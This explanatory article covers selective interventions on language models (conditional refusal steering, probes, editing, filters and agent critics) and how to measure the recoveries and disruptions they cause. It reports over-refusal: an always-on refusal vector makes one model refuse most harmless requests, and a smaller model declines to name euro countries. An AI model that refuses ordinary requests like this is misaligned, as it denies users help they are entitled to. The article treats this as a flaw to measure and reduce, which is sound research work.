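# Designing Model Interventions That Do Nothing When Benefit Is Uncertain

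## What it means for an intervention to do nothing by default

An intervention changes the behaviour of a trained language model by making a small change to its internal state, editing a few of its weights, filtering its text, or adding a second model that interrupts it. Many interventions help on the inputs they were designed for and do harm on others. A selective intervention therefore has a rule for when to act, and on all other inputs the model runs exactly as it would have without the intervention.

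In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) worked with Hermes 2 Pro, an open chat model that refused only 19.33% of 450 harmful requests. They added to the model's internal state a fixed direction associated with refusing, which raised that rate to 98% but also raised the refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from 1% to 91.8%. (A smaller model given the same treatment declined to name two countries that use the euro.) To avoid refusing harmless requests, they added a rule that applies the direction only when a request resembles known harmful ones. The refusal rate then fell to 2.4% on harmless requests and 83.33% on harmful ones.

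If a refusal counts as right on a harmful request and wrong on a harmless one, the unmodified model gets 582 of the 950 requests right. It gets 482 right with the direction always on and 863 with the rule. Keeping the direction always on is therefore worse than not intervening, even on a test set where nearly half the requests are harmful. It would look far worse on ordinary traffic, where a smaller share of requests is harmful. However, the model refuses 66 fewer harmful requests with the rule than with the direction always on.

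### The interventions, and what "off" means for each

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that each update them. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that a designer adds at one or more layers:

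$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ the vector and $\alpha$ the strength. The usual way to get $v$ is to run the model on contrasting examples, such as refusals and compliant replies, and compute the difference in activations. This works to the extent that behaviours correspond to linear directions in activation space, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the behaviours for which researchers have found such directions. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so setting $\alpha$ to zero returns the original model exactly.

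A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. It doesn't change the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) explains that probes add little compute because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Its best probes matched prompted Gemini models with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A probe becomes part of an intervention when a designer picks a threshold and lets any score above it trigger some action. The probe and threshold together form a gate, the rule that determines, for an input or a token, whether the intervention acts and how strongly.

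Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. The edit should also apply to inputs related in meaning to that question, which *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) calls the editing scope. Outside that scope, the model should behave as before, a requirement usually called locality. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) scores locality as one if the edited and original models respond identically to an unrelated query and zero if they don't. An edit written permanently into the weights can't be switched off at run time, so the designer has to compare the two models to check that the edit does nothing on unrelated questions.

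*Beyond Training* (2026) defines runtime filters as a layer between model and user that inspects outputs, and optionally inputs, and blocks or modifies whatever violates a documented policy. OpenAI offers a moderation service that developers call before or after generation. Google's Vertex AI has customers choose one of five blocking thresholds for each of four harm categories. A filter that does nothing passes the text through unchanged.

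An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results. A critic is a second model that reads the agent's record so far and may interrupt. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tests two deliberately crude kinds of interruption. One undoes the agent's last action and lets it retry, and the other appends a warning. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small critics that report every few steps whether the agent is on track or needs correcting.

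*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what "by default" means. It describes a critic for coding agents that sits between the agent and the server running the agent's model. If a review ends in "continue", the agent receives no new advice. If the critic times out or returns something unreadable, the request goes through unchanged. The system departs from the baseline (the same model on the same input with the intervention switched off) only when the critic works and finds a reason to intervene. A system with the same critic and threshold would have the opposite default if it blocked every request whenever the critic crashed.

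### Deploying at all, and acting now

Papers often use phrases like "when to intervene" for two separate decisions. People decide once, based on a trial, whether to use the intervention at all for a given model and task. The gate then determines whether to apply it to each input, token or step.

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a steering method that can do nothing either at individual tokens and layers or for an entire task. While the model runs, probes estimate its error at each token and layer, and a gate sets the steering shift to exactly zero wherever the estimate is at or below a threshold. The designer looks for this threshold beforehand by testing a grid of candidates on a calibration set, labelled examples kept apart from the probes' training data. If no candidate passes a statistical test for improvement, steering stays off for the entire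 task, an outcome called "global abstention". On a set of professional-level exam questions, the reported effect was 0.00 for five of six models, as one would expect if calibration found no threshold worth using.

One mistake that comes from confusing the two decisions is to keep tuning a gate when the intervention shouldn't be deployed at all. Vasudev and colleagues added a critic to an agent built on the open model Qwen-3-8B and ran it on HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts. Across six trigger thresholds, the agent succeeded on 43% to 54% of tasks, compared with 57% with the critic off. They therefore decide whether to deploy separately, using a small pilot and a break-even condition on the baseline's failure rate. The opposite mistake is to reject an intervention because its always-on version does harm. The refusal vector in Hermes 2 Pro loses 100 right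 responses when it is always on but gains 281 behind a gate.

Gates also differ in how often they check their condition. Lee and colleagues check the prompt once and, if the condition holds, steer every token that follows. Other methods repeat the check at each generation step, and *GAPS* (2026) also chooses which individual dimensions of the activation to steer. Mistaking a gate's firing rate per token for its rate per input can greatly understate how many answers it affects. A gate that fires on 2% of tokens would affect about 98% of 200-token answers if the firings were independent. Real firings cluster, so the true figure would be lower.

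Neither decision determines what the intervention should do once it acts. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes this point about safety steering, where a well-timed intervention can still produce a flat refusal when a constructive alternative is available.

### Two meanings of "abstain"

An intervention abstains when it leaves the model unchanged on an input, whatever the model then does. Most writing on abstention in language models is instead about the model declining to answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of that work, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, typically by saying "I don't know". When an intervention abstains, the model may still decline on its own, as Hermes 2 Pro did on about a fifth of the harmful requests.

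An experiment by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, shows the difference between a model abstaining and an intervention abstaining. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option for declining to answer, and steered its activations toward lower or higher confidence. The model declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. The intervention's abstention rate was zero at both settings, because the steering vector was active on every question.

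Steering a model to say "I don't know" is thus an action, and it can do harm, for instance when the model would have answered correctly without it. Both senses of abstention occur in *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), a method for models that take images as well as text. Its steering vector pushes the model toward declining questions that the evidence cannot settle, and a gate scales the push between zero and one according to how active certain abstention-related features already are. The intervention abstains when the gate closes, so the model answers as it normally would, and acts when the gate opens, to make the model abstain. An "abstention rate" for such a system could mean how often the intervention abstains or how often the model does, and the two rates tend to move in opposite directions.

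The word "coverage" causes similar confusion. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention in selective prediction research, where coverage is the fraction of questions answered. In one family of methods the paper studies, the model always produces an answer and a separate confidence check withholds the doubtful ones. If we treat that check as the intervention, it acts when it withholds an answer, so 80% coverage means it acted on 20% of questions.

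Withheld answers also complicate scoring. Zhang and colleagues observe that a withheld answer counts the same as a wrong one in overall accuracy, but the same as a correct one in the hallucination rate. Anyone scoring an intervention that can make a model decline to answer first has to decide how to count withheld answers.

### Counting outcomes

Vasudev and colleagues use a two-by-two table to sort each input by whether the outcome was right or wrong with the intervention off and with it on. The counts below are invented for illustration. The last column shows how many inputs the gate let the intervention act on.

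| | Right with intervention | Wrong with intervention | Total | Intervention acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 57 | 3 | 60 | 6 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 10 | 30 | 40 | 24 |
| **Total** | 67 | 33 | 100 | 30 |

The ten inputs that went from wrong to right are recoveries, and the three that went from right to wrong are disruptions. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of baseline failures that the intervention turns right, 10/40 or 25%. The disruption rate $d$ is the share of baseline successes that it turns wrong, 3/60 or 5%. With $p$ for the baseline's failure rate, here 40%, the net effect on all inputs is

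$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d = 0.4 \times 0.25 - 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.07$$

or seven points of accuracy. The two rates have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other (25% minus 5%) gives a number that means nothing. Mei and colleagues report "rescue" and "regression" rates for Opera on a narrower footing still. Their rescue rate counts only tasks the agent never solved without the critic, and their regression rate only tasks it always solved. Tasks with mixed results across runs drop out of both.

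Overall rates aren't enough to fill in the table. Under the gated vector, Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmless requests rose from 5 to 12 out of 500. The intervention could have caused anywhere from seven to twelve new refusals, depending on how many of the original five requests the model still refused. Finding the exact number requires comparing the outcomes for each request with and without the intervention.

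The last column gives two more quantities. The action rate is the share of inputs on which the intervention acts, 30% here. With a token-level gate, an input counts if the gate fires on any of its tokens. Failure coverage is the share of the baseline's failures on which the intervention acts, 24/40 or 60%.

An intervention's abstention rate is one minus its action rate, so plotting one against the other gives the same straight line for every intervention. A high abstention rate is no achievement in itself, since switching the intervention off gives 100%. Abstaining more also leaves fewer chances to correct failures. If abstaining leaves the model's response unchanged, any failure the gate skips stays a failure, so the recovery rate can't exceed failure coverage, the share of failures the intervention acts on. Failure coverage in turn can't exceed the action rate divided by the model's failure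 rate, $p$. For example, if an intervention acts on 5% of inputs and the model fails on 40%, the intervention reaches at most one failure in eight, even if its gate never selects a success by mistake.

An intervention can act on a failure without fixing it. Of the 30 inputs in the table that were wrong both times, the gate skipped 16, and the intervention acted on the other 14 without success. Hedström and colleagues group all such cases as understeering, but the remedies differ. The 14 need a better intervention, while the 16 need a better gate only if acting on them would have helped. An always-on run, which applies the intervention to every input, would show whether it would have. Suppose that run fixed 14 of the 40 failures and broke 20 of the 60 successes, for an accuracy of 54%. Then the gate reached 10 of the 14 correctable failures and avoided 17 of the 20 breakages. These two figures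 are much more informative about the gate than "abstains 70% of the time".

The share of failures that an intervention can correct may be small. For the Qwen-3-8B agent on HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues estimated the effect of a perfect gate, which would let the critic intervene on every task the agent was going to fail and on no others. Success would rise from 57.0% to 64.7%, leaving more than four fifths of the failures uncorrected.

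## Choosing the baseline and defining harm

Recoveries and disruptions are defined relative to a reference model. Before counting them, a designer has to choose that model, which outcome counts as right, which inputs to test and how much loss to tolerate.

The baseline should be the model exactly as it ran before the intervention, including any earlier training. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about images, then compared several ways of teaching it to pick "none of the above" when no option fits. The initial training corrected 57 answers, and one of the later methods, CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, lost 17 of them again. A comparison with the original model would miss those 17 losses, because the original model also got those questions wrong.

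The outcome and the inputs also need to be chosen carefully, because "none of the above" is correct only when a question is unanswerable. Zhang's method, ReFrain, leaves the trained model unchanged and uses a small classifier to decide when to replace its answer with "none of the above". At the classifier's default threshold, the system gets 92.16% of unanswerable questions right, up from 54.63%, but it also overwrites 298 correct answers to answerable questions. A test set containing only unanswerable questions would show the improvement but not these losses.

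Zhang set the tolerable loss in advance, at either zero or 0.5% of answerable questions. At the 0.5% setting, ReFrain got 74.05% of unanswerable questions right and lost 8 correct answers on the 5,626 answerable questions.

### Four meanings of "no harm"

People who call an intervention harmless may mean any of four things.

| Definition | Requirement | Harm that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| No loss on average | The net effect is zero or positive | Losses that gains on other inputs offset |
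| No loss in any named group | The net effect is zero or positive in every group the designer lists | Losses that gains in the same group offset, and losses in groups nobody listed |
| No input made worse | The disruption rate is zero | None on the tested inputs |
| No change on a control set | The model behaves as before on inputs unrelated to the target | Any damage outside the control set |

In the invented example of 100 inputs, there was no loss on average, but the results for three inputs got worse. Whether any group did worse overall depends on which groups those three inputs belong to. If all three are in a group of 20 inputs with only one recovery, that group has a net loss of two right answers.

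An intervention that makes no input worse can't cause a loss in any group. If every input belongs to exactly one group, an intervention that causes no loss in any group can't cause a loss on average. However, an intervention can cause no average loss and still harm a group, or cause no loss in any group and still make some inputs worse. The control-set definition rules out every change, even an improvement, but only on the inputs chosen for the set.

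### What the average leaves open

Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. Let $x$ be the share of all inputs that the intervention makes worse and $y$ the share it corrects. Accuracy rises by $y - x$, so $y = x + 0.04$. It is possible that $x$ is zero and the intervention simply corrected 4% of inputs. To find the largest possible $x$, note that every input made worse is wrong with the intervention on, and only 16% of inputs are. At that limit the intervention corrects all 20% of inputs that the baseline got wrong, and breaks a fifth of those it got right. With $a_0$ for accuracy without the intervention and $a_1$ for accuracy with it, the general rule is

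$$\max(0,\; a_0 - a_1) \;\le\; x \;\le\; \min(a_0,\; 1 - a_1)$$

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls $x$ the "fraction negatively affected" and proves that no analysis of the two averages can narrow this range. If half of users click on a link in the old version of a page and half click on it in the new version, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half the users to start clicking and the other half to stop.

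Splitting the inputs into groups can narrow the range, because the rule applies within each group. Suppose the rise from 80% to 84% combines two equal halves, one going from 70% to 90% and the other from 90% to 78%. At least 12% of the second half got worse, which is 6% of all inputs, so the range is now 6% to 16%. Kallus found a similar effect in data on French job-seekers. Moving people from private to public job counselling slightly raised the average re-employment rate, and the averages alone were consistent with no harm to anyone. Accounting for the job-seekers' characteristics raised the lower bound above zero, so some people must have been harmed.

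### Harm to an individual

Researchers in medicine and statistics disagree about whether harm to individuals should count separately from the average outcome. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that it should. They define the harm of an action as how much better off a person would have been under a chosen default action. For example, suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% recovery, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived untreated, so its harm is 0.1, while the harm of treatment 1 is zero.

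Richens and colleagues also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the average improvement over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2). With right and wrong answers in place of recovery and death, this difference is the net effect. Maximising accuracy therefore treats a disruption and a missed recovery as equally bad. They propose an extra penalty $\lambda$ on harm, so that one disruption counts as much as $1 + \lambda$ recoveries. The invented example has ten recoveries and three disruptions, so the intervention stays worthwhile until a disruption counts for more than about 3.3 recoveries. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, they could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up 2% of the treatment's effect.

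Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reject this approach. They argue that whenever a penalty on harm changes a decision, fewer patients recover. In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without. The share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 21%, but treating everyone produces the most recoveries whatever that share is. They add that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so the data can't show how many patients a treatment harms.

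Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question the extra weight. It treats a death caused by treatment as worse than a death caused by failing to treat, although a patient dies in either case. They also note that doctors may accept two treatments as equally good on average even if some patients would do worse on one of them. They instead say that a treatment harms a patient if it has a worse expected outcome for people with the same known, relevant features. Avoiding harm in this sense is close to requiring no loss in any named group.

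Another objection is that choosing among three or more options by comparing them in pairs can lead in a circle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented tuberculosis example with six grades of outcome, from death to full cure. Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Such a circle can't arise when answers are simply right or wrong, because benefit then exceeds harm exactly when accuracy rises. Designers who grade answers more finely can avoid it by comparing every candidate with the same baseline.

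Koch, Imai and Strzalecki give the strongest defence of penalising harm in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026). They prove that such preferences are consistent if they apply to what happened together with what would have happened otherwise. They respond to an example from *Russian roulette* (2024), in which a rule of this kind prefers a one-in-six chance of death to a one-in-seven chance, by applying the same numbers to bail. If 6/7 of defendants avoid rearrest under cash bail and 5/6 when released without it, and the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm that the court causes. The proof shows that penalising harm can be coherent, but it doesn't resolve Dawid and Senn's objection. A designer who penalises disruptions still needs a reason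 to accept lower accuracy.

### Negative flips

One such reason comes from software updates. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studies image classifiers that replace older ones. Other software often depends on the old model's right answers, so a new error can break it even if the total number of errors falls. The paper calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip.

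Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Yan and colleagues divide by all inputs. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) divide by the inputs that the old model got right, which makes their rate the same as the disruption rate $d$. The three flips in the invented example give 3% by the first method and 5% by the second.

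Yan and colleagues also compare the rate with the one expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. For accuracies of 80% and 84%, that is 0.80 × 0.16, or 12.8% of inputs. Two networks of the same design, trained separately, produced about 30% of the flips that unrelated errors would have. An intervention meant to leave most inputs alone should produce far fewer.

A language model can answer the same question with the intervention off and then on, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. The objection that nobody can observe both outcomes therefore mostly doesn't apply to language models. Zhang compared individual answers this way for CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, which lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, and found that 62 answers became wrong and 41 became right. The bounds are still useful when a paper reports only overall accuracy with and without the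 intervention, or in a live trial where each user sees one version.

Dawid and Senn allow that both outcomes are knowable in a fully deterministic system. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, makes a model nearly deterministic. Sheng and Lu use it so that each input has one reproducible answer per model.

### Separating harm from rerun noise

Models often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A designer who runs the baseline and the intervention only once each will mistake some of this randomness for harm. A second baseline run shows how many changes to expect from randomness alone. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, 30 go from right to wrong between the two baseline runs, and 45 do so between the first baseline run and the intervention. The intervention then accounts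 for about 15 of the 45.

Reruns flip about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. So noise inflates both the recovery rate and the disruption rate, but on average it cancels out of the net effect.

The estimate of 15 is rough. If no input appears in both counts, its standard error is about $\sqrt{45 + 30}$, or 8.7, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 32. The estimate can also understate the damage, because fewer flips on some inputs can offset new flips on others. Suppose the baseline gets 120 of the inputs right half the time and is consistent on the rest. Two baseline runs will then produce 120 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 30 right-to-wrong flips on average. Now suppose the intervention raises the success rate on those 120 inputs to 75%, but breaks 30 inputs that the baseline always got right. The unstable inputs contribute 120 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 15 flips and the broken ones 30,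 for a total of 45. Subtracting the 30 baseline flips gives an estimate of 15, half the number of reliable answers that the intervention broke.

Running both versions repeatedly on every input would expose this. The tester can then estimate each input's chance of success with the intervention off and on, and count a drop as harm. *Russian roulette* proposes the same shift for medicine, from a fixed outcome per patient to a probability. Koch and colleagues object that a preference about harm can be extended to such probabilities in more than one way. A designer who does this should therefore state the formula. Random differences between two batches of runs will also look like small harms, so the tester still has to compare the baseline with itself.

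Selective interventions allow a correction that takes less compute. Where the gate does not act, the tester can copy the baseline's answer instead of sampling a new one. If the gate acts on 30% of inputs and is no more likely to act on unstable ones, the expected noise falls from 30 flips to 9. For a gate that works token by token, the tester can copy the baseline's answer up to the first token where the gate acts.

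Retraining can change a model's predictions even without an intervention. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of images, which implies about 5.2% negative flips (images that go from right to wrong) if gains and losses were equal. If an intervention requires retraining, a fair comparison includes a model retrained without it.

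### Control sets

A tester needs to know the right answers to count flips, but with a control set only has to check whether the model behaves as it did before the intervention.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) also uses control sets in training. Its method, DSAS, adds a gate to an existing steering method so that the steering strength varies from token to token. DSAS starts from three sets of examples: a source set showing the behaviour to remove, a target set showing the desired behaviour, and a control set of neutral inputs that steering should leave alone. For reducing toxic language, each set had 32 sentences.

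One version of DSAS trains the gate and the steering together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{S \to T} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_C$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{S \to T}$ decreases as the activations of steered source sentences become more like those of target sentences. The term $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the average squared distance between each control sentence's activations with and without steering, so any departure from the unsteered baseline on a control sentence raises the loss. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_C$. Without $\mathcal{L}_C$, the gate learned to steer at nearly full strength everywhere.

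The control set can be the same as the target set only if the target is broad. To make toxic text harmless, for example, a designer can use ordinary harmless text for both. In one demonstration with a narrow target, researchers steered a model away from bananas (a stand-in for offensive content), using sentences about bananas as the source set and refusals as the target set. If the refusals had also served as the control set, training would have protected only refusals, and the model might have started refusing ordinary requests. The researchers used a control set of sentences with a similar structure about other subjects, such as the scientific name of the domestic cat. They criticise the method of Hedström and colleagues for assuming that the inputs to protect are the same as the target examples.

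A control set can't reveal damage outside the areas it tests. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) uses 50 unrelated questions to check whether updating a fact has degraded a model in general. To find damage closer to the updated fact, it also tests facts up to five links away and counts those the model got right before the update but wrong after it. Fifty questions are also too few to rule out rare changes. Even if none of the 50 answers changed, the true rate of change on such questions could be almost 6% at 95% confidence.

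### How much loss to tolerate

Most useful interventions cause some measurable loss, so a designer needs a margin of acceptable loss. Medical researchers call a new treatment non-inferior if a trial rules out that it is worse than the standard treatment by more than a margin set in advance.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues apply a margin of this kind when they compare steering methods. They allow at most a 5% rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a 3% fall in accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, both relative to the unmodified model. Within these limits, the best method for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, cut toxic output from 25.50% to 3.98%. The model's perplexity rose from 13.65 to 14.32, just under the limit of 14.33. Designers who tune an intervention within a margin should expect to use most of it, so they should choose a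 margin whose full loss they would accept.

A measured loss inside the margin isn't enough to show non-inferiority, because the true loss may be larger. Suppose the margin is one point of accuracy, and 1,000 test inputs produce 45 disruptions and 40 recoveries. The measured loss is half a point, with a standard error of about 0.9 points, so losses of up to about two points remain plausible (at one-sided 95% confidence). The intervention fails the non-inferiority test because that range extends beyond the margin.

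A margin of zero also depends on the sample. At its zero-loss setting, ReFrain lost none of the trained model's right answers on the 5,626 answerable test questions. When Zhang repeated the procedure on two models without the task training, it lost 2 right answers on one and 4 on the other. Zhang shows that, after zero losses on $K$ groups of calibration questions, the chance of any loss in a new group of the same kind is at most $1/(K+1)$. With 183 groups, the bound is about 0.5% per group, but it would not hold for questions of a different kind.

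### When doing nothing does damage

An intervention that never acts satisfies all four definitions of "no harm", but this is reassuring only if the baseline is acceptable. The unmodified Hermes 2 Pro failed to refuse about four fifths of harmful requests, and none of those failures counts as harm when the unmodified model is the reference. As with Sarvet and Stensrud's point about deaths from failing to treat, a definition that counts only new errors leaves out those an intervention could have prevented.

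Richens and colleagues leave the default open for this reason. They suggest a placebo for measuring the harm of a medicine, but standard clinical practice for measuring the harm of a negligent decision. The choice of default can change whether an intervention counts as harmful. Hermes 2 Pro refused more harmful requests with a gated refusal vector than with no vector, but fewer than with the vector always on. If the always-on version is already deployed, adding the gate lets more harmful requests through, and the designer has to justify that by the harmless requests the model no longer refuses.

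The default can also be an older model that people already trust. Sheng and Lu tested this by sending the 10% of inputs most at risk of a negative flip to the previous version. In one update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, this caught 29.4% of the negative flips on a coding test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other cases, it caught 30.8% and 40.0% of the flips without a clear net gain, because the old model also got some inputs wrong that the new one got right. An older model is therefore a safe default only for inputs on which it does better than the new one.

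Another option is to hand the decision to a person. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that choose between two actions or defer to an expert or a trusted policy. In this setup, deferring is worth the average of the two actions' outcomes plus a fixed bonus $p$, so it beats the better action whenever the two expected outcomes differ by less than $2p$. If the actions succeed 80% and 83% of the time and the bonus is 0.02, deferring is worth 0.835, slightly more than the better action's 0.83.

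That bonus is an assumption about the expert. It doesn't apply when abstaining means leaving the model unchanged, because abstaining is then worth exactly what the baseline achieves on the input. If the default is to defer to a person, the designer should replace the assumed bonus with that person's measured accuracy on the deferred cases, which are likely to be harder than average, and subtract a penalty for the delay.

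## Testing whether to deploy the intervention at all

An intervention with recovery rate $r$ and disruption rate $d$ is worth using on a task if its net effect, $pr - (1-p)d$, is positive. Collecting the terms in the baseline's failure rate $p$ gives $p(r+d) > d$, so the intervention helps on average exactly when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. It is 50% if the disruption and recovery rates are equal, and 80% if the disruption rate is four times the recovery rate. When a model rarely fails, the intervention has few failures to recover and many successes to disrupt, so the same intervention can help a weak agent and harm a strong one.

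Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a critic. They ran one on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with an agent built on Qwen-3-8B. The agent failed about 89% of the tasks. The critic recovered about 12% of those failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent's failure rate was higher than this, so the critic was predicted to help, with a gain of 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or about 4.7 percentage points.

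This condition applies to a whole set of tasks, but a gate can make a similar comparison for each input, using that input's estimated chance of failure.

### An accurate critic that did not help

Vasudev and colleagues wanted to know whether a critic that predicts failure well also prevents it. They trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters on 7,636 steps from past agent runs, labelling each step by whether the run eventually succeeded. On new tasks, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94, which means it would rate a randomly chosen failure as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen success 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

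The critic intervened when it predicted a probability of failure above 60%, up to three times per task. It either rolled back the agent's last action or appended a warning. The researchers tried each method with and without recalibrating the critic's probabilities, making four versions. They tested these on agents built on three models, using 100 HotPotQA questions, 30 tasks from GAIA (a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and other tools) and 202 ALFWorld tasks. The table shows each agent's success rate with the critic off, followed by its rate with the best of the four versions.

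| Agent model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, none of the 24 combinations of agent, benchmark and version raised the success rate. MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA even with the best version. The only gains were on ALFWorld, where the largest was 2.8 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.014. This gain came from the best of four versions, and if the p-value does not already account for that, a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the result as evidence that the critic helps on ALFWorld, but not as a precise estimate of how much.

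### Where the damage came from

No threshold brought the Qwen agent up to its baseline on HotPotQA, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the losses. The agent succeeded on 57% of tasks alone, 51% when the critic interrupted it at its usual threshold, and 49% when it was interrupted about as often at random steps. The difference between the critic and random interruption is well within the noise for 100 tasks. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent at all, and the critic's accuracy did little to reduce it.

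Every recorded disruption was on a task that the agent would have solved on its own at step 0 or 1. In one task, for example, the Qwen agent had to name the star of *Roseanne* who is in *Scream 2*. It had the right answer immediately, but the critic interrupted it at step 0 and it began to search. The search triggered another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA questions that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

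The number of interruptions doesn't explain why the agents differed so much. Without recalibration, the critic interrupted GLM-4.7 an average of 2.5 times per task and MiniMax-M2.1 2.8 times. With rollback, GLM-4.7 lost nothing on HotPotQA and MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend blocking interventions before step 2, which they say recovers two to three points. But a restriction that helps on one benchmark can remove the benefit on another. On ALFWorld, under a rule that allowed only late interventions, the Qwen agent scored 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 5.8% for the agent alone.

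### What a 50-task pilot can show

A small pilot estimates the disruption rate $d$ least precisely when the agent usually fails, which is also when the break-even condition is most likely to favour intervening. At 10.7% success, a run of 50 tasks contains about five successes, and the estimate of $d$ rests on those alone. If the critic disrupts three of the five, the 95% interval for $d$ runs from 15% to 95%. Even with $r$ fixed at 12%, the break-even failure rate could be anywhere from 55% to 89%.

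The published pilot rates match what three runs of each task would give. The critic would then have disrupted 9 of 16 successes and recovered 16 of 134 failures. With those counts, the interval for $d$ would still be 30% to 80%, and the true uncertainty is larger because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

The net effect is easier to estimate because it doesn't require dividing by a handful of successes. With $C$ recoveries and $B$ disruptions in $N$ pairs of runs, it is $(C-B)/N$, with a standard error of about

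$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{B + C - \frac{(C-B)^2}{N}}$$

For 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions in 150 pairs, the gain is 4.7 points with a standard error of 3.3. The 95% interval runs from −1.8 to 11.2 points, so the pilot is compatible with a large gain or a small loss.

Checking whether the pilot's failure rate exceeds break-even adds no evidence if all three rates come from the same pairs, because $p > d/(r+d)$ is then equivalent to $C > B$. The condition makes a prediction only when $r$ and $d$ are applied to tasks with a different failure rate, and the published results suggest that this works badly. The Qwen agent failed 94.2% of the tasks in the full ALFWorld test. At that failure rate, the pilot's rates predict that rollback would gain about 8 points, but it gained 1.1 with recalibration and 2.1 without.

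Recovery and disruption rates measured on HotPotQA predict the wrong sign for the intervention's effect on GAIA. In one HotPotQA run, the critic recovered 7 of the Qwen agent's 42 failures and disrupted 11 of its 58 successes. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 53% of tasks. The same agent failed 81% of GAIA tasks, which implies a gain of about 10 points, but rollback lost between 4 and 7 points. With only 30 tasks, the loss could be noise, but a true gain of 10 points is unlikely. Vasudev and colleagues warn against using a pilot from one domain to decide about another.

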